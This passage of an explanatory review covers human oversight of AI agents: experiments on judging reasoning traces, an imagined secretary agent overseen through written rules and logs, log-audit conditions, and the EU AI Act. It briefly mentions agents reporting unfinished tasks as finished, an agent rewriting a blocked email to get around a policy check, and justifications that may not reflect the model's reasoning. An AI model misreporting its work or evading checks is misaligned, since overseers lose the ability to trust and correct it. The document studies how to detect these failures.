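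A second experiment with 88 students also found no overall gain in accuracy from the fuller display, although people decided faster. But when Tatasciore and colleagues combined their studies of this task, they found that the fuller display improved accuracy. They suggest that mixing the two displays in the first experiment may have kept students from learning how to use the calculations.

### Reasoning that sounds right

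Language models' written reasoning may not reflect how they reached their answers, so people could find it convincing for the wrong reasons. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people who had finished high school to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each group had 25 people.

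| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| the model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| an argument that the answer was correct | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted almost exactly the same share of wrong answers with the reasoning trace as without it. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces can make wrong answers harder to detect. People accepted more right answers with the trace, so it may have helped a little. They accepted the fewest wrong answers when shown arguments on both sides, but the difference was only about seven answers in each group and could be chance.

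People may miss an agent's errors because its process looks reasonable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to check the results of an agent that browses the web, and those who accepted a wrong result often gave this reason in interviews. People judged 39 percent of the wrong results correctly when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65 percent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks could account for some of the gap. In a later test with another 12 people, a new display based on that list helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. It also made them more confident when they missed an error.

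People's preferences are a poor guide to which format works. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people looked for errors that the researchers had planted in a language model's reasoning. They preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step reasoning was more helpful for finding the errors.

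### Stopping a robot's arm

With a physical robot, an overseer also has to notice a mistake in time. Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Eyes*, asked 33 people to give a robot instructions such as putting a bottle on a red plate, and to say "stop" if it made a mistake. The researchers made the robot pick up the wrong object in some trials and choose the wrong plate in others. The robot's on-screen eyes turned towards whatever it would reach for next. In half the trials, the eyes also displayed a mirror image of that object or plate.

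With the mirror images, people stopped the robot after 9.5 seconds on average, compared with 10.3 without them. The images accurately showed the robot's next target, but didn't show why it chose that target. When the robot was about to use the wrong plate, a few people stopped it around 10 seconds earlier than people typically did without the images. Most seemed to notice the wrong plate but waited for the arm to move towards it. Krüger and colleagues think they may have been unsure what the robot's look at the plate meant, because a robot can look at a plate without planning to put anything on it.

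## A secretary agent overseen through its rules and logs

In most of these experiments, people judged one decision at a time, which is impractical when an agent makes decisions all day. In their paper on anticipatory oversight, Baum and colleagues discuss an imagined agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on anything that needs her attention. It works continuously and gets through dozens of items an hour.

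Suppose the agent handles 40 items an hour. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers took about 33 seconds per request with the screen that led to the fewest unsafe approvals. At that speed, approving one action per item would take the researcher about 22 minutes of every hour, time in which she could answer much of the mail herself.

She could look at weekly totals instead. She might learn that the agent answered 900 messages and declined 30 meetings, but not whose meetings it declined or whether she would have declined them too. She might also notice that a total looks wrong only after the harm has happened.

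Baum and colleagues propose that she oversee the agent mostly before and after it acts. She writes down rules, values and the conditions under which it must stop and ask her. The agent works within these, and she later reads its logs and justifications and revises what she wrote. She can still intervene while it is working, but mainly when one of her conditions is met.

### Near and distant reasons

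The proposal depends on a distinction between near ("proximal") and distant ("distal") reasons, which Baum and colleagues take from the philosophers Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio. A near reason bears on a single action at the time, such as a request to send a draft. A distant reason is a plan, value or commitment that covers many actions, such as protecting unpublished work. Mecacci's example is a self-driving car that slows, merges and gives way at the right moments, but doesn't follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

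The secretary agent can fail in the same way. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good immediate reason, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled the calendar, so most of the refusals go to students. The researcher considers supervising students one of her main duties, but the agent's behaviour doesn't track that commitment, because it would have declined the same meetings if she had cared nothing about students.

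A human secretary would probably learn about this commitment by working in the group and talking to her. Baum and colleagues argue that an agent can't be relied on to learn this way, so she has to state her distant reasons explicitly. A language model may have learned in training that researchers often keep manuscripts confidential, but it won't have learned how strict this researcher wants to be.

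### What the researcher writes down

Baum and colleagues call the document a normative agenda and describe four kinds of content. An agenda for the secretary agent might include these entries:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| purposes | answer other researchers' routine questions promptly |
| limits of authority | attachments may go to academics she has written to before, but not to journalists |
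| considerations | unpublished work is confidential; supervision matters more than outside meetings |
| conditions for escalation | ask her if the recipient is unknown |

Many entries come from roles she already has. As a supervisor, she owes her students time, and as a member of her university, she has to follow its confidentiality policy. Her roles can conflict, for example when a student urgently needs help on the day a funder expects a report. She may not decide which comes first until the agent has to choose.

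The entries are default rules with exceptions. The agent may normally decline unsolicited requests from the media, but not if the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. Baum and colleagues suggest Horty's logic as one way to represent such rules. They also assume that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. For example, new results in a manuscript are a reason to send it to a co-author but a reason not to send it to a competitor. They therefore don't expect anyone to write a complete agenda in advance.

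Something also has to make the agent follow the agenda. This could be training, a component inside the agent such as GRACE's moral module, or outside controls on which tools the agent can use.

### One confidential email

Suppose a statistician at another university asks how the group dealt with missing data. The answer is in an unpublished manuscript that the researcher is writing with a co-author.

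1. **Setting the agenda.** The researcher has written the entries above. She could have tried them on simulated messages first.
2. **Acting.** The agent finds that she has written to the statistician before, so the rule on attachments allows it to send the manuscript. The entry on confidentiality doesn't stop it, because the agent consults such considerations only when the more specific rules don't settle the case. The agent sends the manuscript and logs the request, the recipient, the file, the rule and a short justification.
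3. **Inspecting.** On Friday, she sorts the log by attachment and sees that the manuscript went to six people that week. Each entry gives a reasonable near reason: the person asked, the manuscript was relevant, and the recipient was a fellow researcher. But six copies are far more than she would have allowed.
4. **Revising.** She adds a rule that unpublished manuscripts may go only to co-authors, and that the agent must ask her about anyone else. She ranks it above the rule on attachments.
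5. **Acting again.** The next time someone asks for the manuscript, the agent drafts a reply without it and asks her what to do.

The revision can't retrieve the six copies. Inspection is also periodic, so it has the same weakness as the totals, although the researcher now has the individual entries and something to compare them with. A rule to escalate the first time any document leaves the group would have stopped the statistician's email. Baum and colleagues recommend reviewing at several intervals, from checks during a working session to a broader revision when the researcher's role changes.

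The mail system can confirm who received the manuscript, but a justification written by a language model should be treated as cautiously as a chain of thought. Baum and colleagues rely on the claim that a system's reasons can faithfully explain its outputs if those outputs respond to reasons robustly enough. The experiments with hints suggest that nobody should assume a language model's outputs meet that condition.

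### Four failures and who answers for them

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways the process could have failed if the manuscript reaches the wrong person. In the table, "provider" means the company that supplies the system.

| Failure | How it could expose the manuscript | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| specification | the agenda lets the agent send any attachment to known academics | the researcher |
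| translation | she limits manuscripts to co-authors, but the system turns this into a block on files with "draft" in their names | the provider |
| compliance | the system has the right rule, but the agent sends the file anyway | the provider |
| inspection | the log shows the earlier copies, but nobody reads it | the researcher, or the provider if the log is unreadable |

Someone who knows what the agenda should contain can find a specification failure by reading it. An investigator has to see the rule as the system represents it to distinguish a translation failure from a compliance failure, which is possible with a symbolic reasoner. If the agenda is only text in a language model's prompt, the log could look the same whether the model misinterpreted the rule or interpreted it correctly and didn't follow it. The provider is responsible in both cases, but would need to know which failure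 occurred to repair the system.

"Answering" here means owing an explanation to people entitled to one, such as the co-author whose work leaked or the student who lost supervision. The researcher can owe an explanation without deserving blame. She may be able to justify what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or she may have an excuse, such as that she couldn't reasonably have known about a gap in the agenda. If she has neither, she may deserve blame.

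Baum and colleagues think she owes an answer even when none of the four failures occurred. Suppose her rules were sensible and she checked the logs carefully, but a confidential draft leaked in a way nobody could have foreseen. The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to respond to. Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's authors, replies that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general. His reply is a convincing reason for her to explain what precautions she took, but it would be a poor reason to make her pay for the damage. Baum and colleagues leave compensation as a separate question.

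More than one party can owe a full answer for the same harm. If the researcher's rules were too loose and the provider's software also ignored one of them, neither party can avoid explaining its own failure by pointing to the other's. Baum and colleagues limit this analysis to one person in charge of one or more agents. They don't work out who answers when several people share oversight or when agents negotiate with one another.

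### Whether this is only an appearance of control

A dated agenda, a schedule of inspections and a folder of logs can look like control even if nobody influences what the agent does. Baum and colleagues accept this objection and call such a case oversight theatre. They reply that three features of their proposal make the theatre easier to recognise. An agenda that includes reasons and exceptions looks different from a compliance checklist. Reading records for patterns across many actions involves more than storing them. And the researcher has to answer for harm whether or not she completed the paperwork. They acknowledge that these features don't prevent the illusion of control.

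The reply is weaker than it seems, because someone has to look for these signs, and a thoughtful agenda may still have no effect on the agent. A test for tracking, in which the researcher changes a rule and sends the agent a simulated request, would give better evidence. The history of revisions would also help, because if a busy agent's agenda has stayed the same through a year of inspections, the inspections probably aren't finding much.

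The work is also demanding. Baum and colleagues expect the arrangement to fail if the person in charge has no time or tools for it, and they note that a million justifications are useless if no human can read them. They set three requirements for the system:

- It must be able to hold the agenda as reasons with exceptions.
- It must let people read the agent's behaviour against the agenda.
- It must pass revisions on to the agent quickly and reliably.

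They think current agents don't meet these requirements. They cite, among other evidence, a study of live agents that identified eleven kinds of failure, including agents reporting that they had finished tasks when they hadn't. They conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until agents can meet the requirements. They didn't test any of this on a working secretary agent, so they haven't measured how long inspection takes or how many problems it catches.

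### When a log counts as evidence

An agent that reports unfinished work as finished shouldn't be the only source for its own log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. Its example is a company's agent that reads customer records and sends an email, which the recipient later reports for disclosing private information, but the same conditions apply to the manuscript.

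| Condition | Auditor's question | What the log needs for the manuscript email |
|---|---|---|
| action recoverability | What happened? | the recipient, the message and the exact file |
| lifecycle coverage | In what context? | earlier attempts, blocks and approvals |
| policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | whether the work was unpublished and the recipient was a co-author |
| responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | the chain from the researcher through the agent to the mail tool |
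| evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | protection against later changes |

A reviewer may judge an action differently after seeing what led to it. In the company example, a policy check blocks the agent's first email. The agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the final email, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the check.

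An audit of the log can show that the agent complied with a rule, that it violated the rule, or that the log has too little information to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that the third result follows whenever a field that the rule depends on is missing from all the relevant entries. For example, if the log never records whether a file is unpublished, an audit can't determine whether the agent followed the researcher's new rule, however many other entries the log contains. She should therefore check the log's fields each time she adds a rule.

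They grade protection against tampering on four levels:

- **Level 0:** anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed.
- **Level 1:** nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- **Level 2:** each entry contains a code calculated from the one before, so changing one breaks the links after it.
- **Level 3:** digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without relying on the original system.

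Even the highest level shows only that nobody changed the entry afterwards. If the agent misidentified the statistician as a co-author, the signed log will still contain the mistake.

Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis to show that such records are practical. Aegis is a program that intercepts each tool call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person, and keeps signed, linked records. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of calls. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. If the secretary agent made 300 tool calls an hour, the typical delay would add up to about two and a half seconds.

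That figure doesn't include the time a person spends on held calls. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set, but it wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. At 300 calls an hour, that would mean three or four false alarms an hour, which might bother the researcher more than the delay. The records are more reliable for identifying which component made a call than for tracing the chain of instructions behind it.

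A log that stores the full content of every call would also create a confidentiality problem, because everyone who can read the log could read the unpublished manuscript. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how an auditor may collect and keep evidence. One solution would be to log a code that identifies the file and store the file elsewhere under stricter access.

If the logs are missing, an auditor can recover only a little. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text each agent writes. With the agents' names removed, it identified the right agent in 21 to 24 percent of cases, compared with at most about 4 percent for other methods. That could give an investigator a lead, but it would be weak evidence against anyone.

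Like the traces of the guards on language-model agents, a log can meet all five conditions without explaining why the agent chose its action.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on both logs and human oversight, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 in the European Commission's text of the Act requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The fields include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

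Article 14, in the Commission's text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
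- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

Under Article 26, in the Commission's text, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for enforcement were late. It left the wording of the three articles unchanged. The new dates, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms, are:

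- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification and recruitment
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

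An agent that only answers a researcher's mail probably wouldn't count as high-risk. It might if she also used it to screen job applications. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples to help classify systems, but the examples aren't meant to be exhaustive.

Articles 12 and 14 don't require a reasoning trace. Article 12 requires logs of events but doesn't mention reasons. Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example of what to take into account when interpreting a system's output. A provider could use a trace to help overseers interpret decisions and notice unexpected behaviour, but the overseers must also be able to override and stop the system.

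Baum and colleagues argue that their proposal fits Article 14. They connect readable logs with the duty to enable monitoring, and an agenda written as reasons with the duty to enable interpretation. For the power to override and stop the system, they point to the ability to revise the agenda, together with outside controls. That power depends almost entirely on the outside controls, because a rule revised after an email is sent comes too late to stop it. They leave open whether writing an agenda could change a system so substantially that the law would treat the organisation using it as its provider, with all of a provider's duties.
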